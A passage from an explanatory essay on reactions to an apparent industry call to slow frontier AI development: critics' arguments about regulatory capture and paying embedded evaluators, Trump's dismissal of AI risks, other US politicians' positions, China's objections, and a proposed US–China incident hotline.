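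Sacks is right that a company can slow itself, but its competitors can then keep going, and in Gan's earlier racing model one company's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule did. Whether the charge of regulatory capture holds depends on the rule. Rich companies can more easily afford audits and risk reports, but a waiting period for models that advance the frontier delays the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, raises a different worry, according to Freedom Bunker. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about how to align the officials who could shut it down.

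Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, makes the best-argued case against letting companies design the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but thinks that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that his commercial ambitions outweigh his fears. In September, Karpf observed that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

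Karpf's most specific objection is to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and can impose heavy penalties. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab's employees do will eventually apply to join them, and evaluators who earn as much will probably depend on the industry's investors for their salaries. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Karpf would rather see agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission use the powers they already have.

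In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this. He wants the law to require evaluators and let the government block models, and he says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. These measures still don't remove the problem of money. Congress could charge every frontier company a fee and have a public agency hire and assign the evaluators, perhaps with a waiting period before they could take industry jobs. Without something like this, Karpf's comparison with Enron remains a fair warning.

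### Washington and Beijing

Several of Amodei's rivals supported him within days, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. President Trump did not, telling reporters in Ireland on September 13, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He said some guardrails were possible but that critics were raising dangers that wouldn't happen, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. The next day he called the concerns a "hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips and might lose sales in a slowdown.

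Trump also argued that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. He has some grounds, since his administration used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models earlier in the year. But those powers weren't designed to limit the pace of AI development across the industry, and officials can use them against one company but not its competitors.

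Other American politicians were more open to new rules. Vice President JD Vance said people shouldn't fear AI but acknowledged its risks. Democratic Senator Mark Kelly and Republican Senator Ted Cruz both called for attention to the dangers, and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress. By late September, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The accord Trump signed with six companies a few days later was voluntary.

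China's government objected mainly to the part of Amodei's plan that would hold China back. Its foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI worldwide, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. The ministry called for open and inclusive development and rejected attempts to restrict China's technology. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality. These statements don't rule out a mutual limit, but they suggest that China would want something in return, probably easier access to chips.

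In September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help officials deal with an accident that crosses borders, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone trains the next model. IFP recommends that the United States also use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The two governments could start that work without agreeing to slow down.
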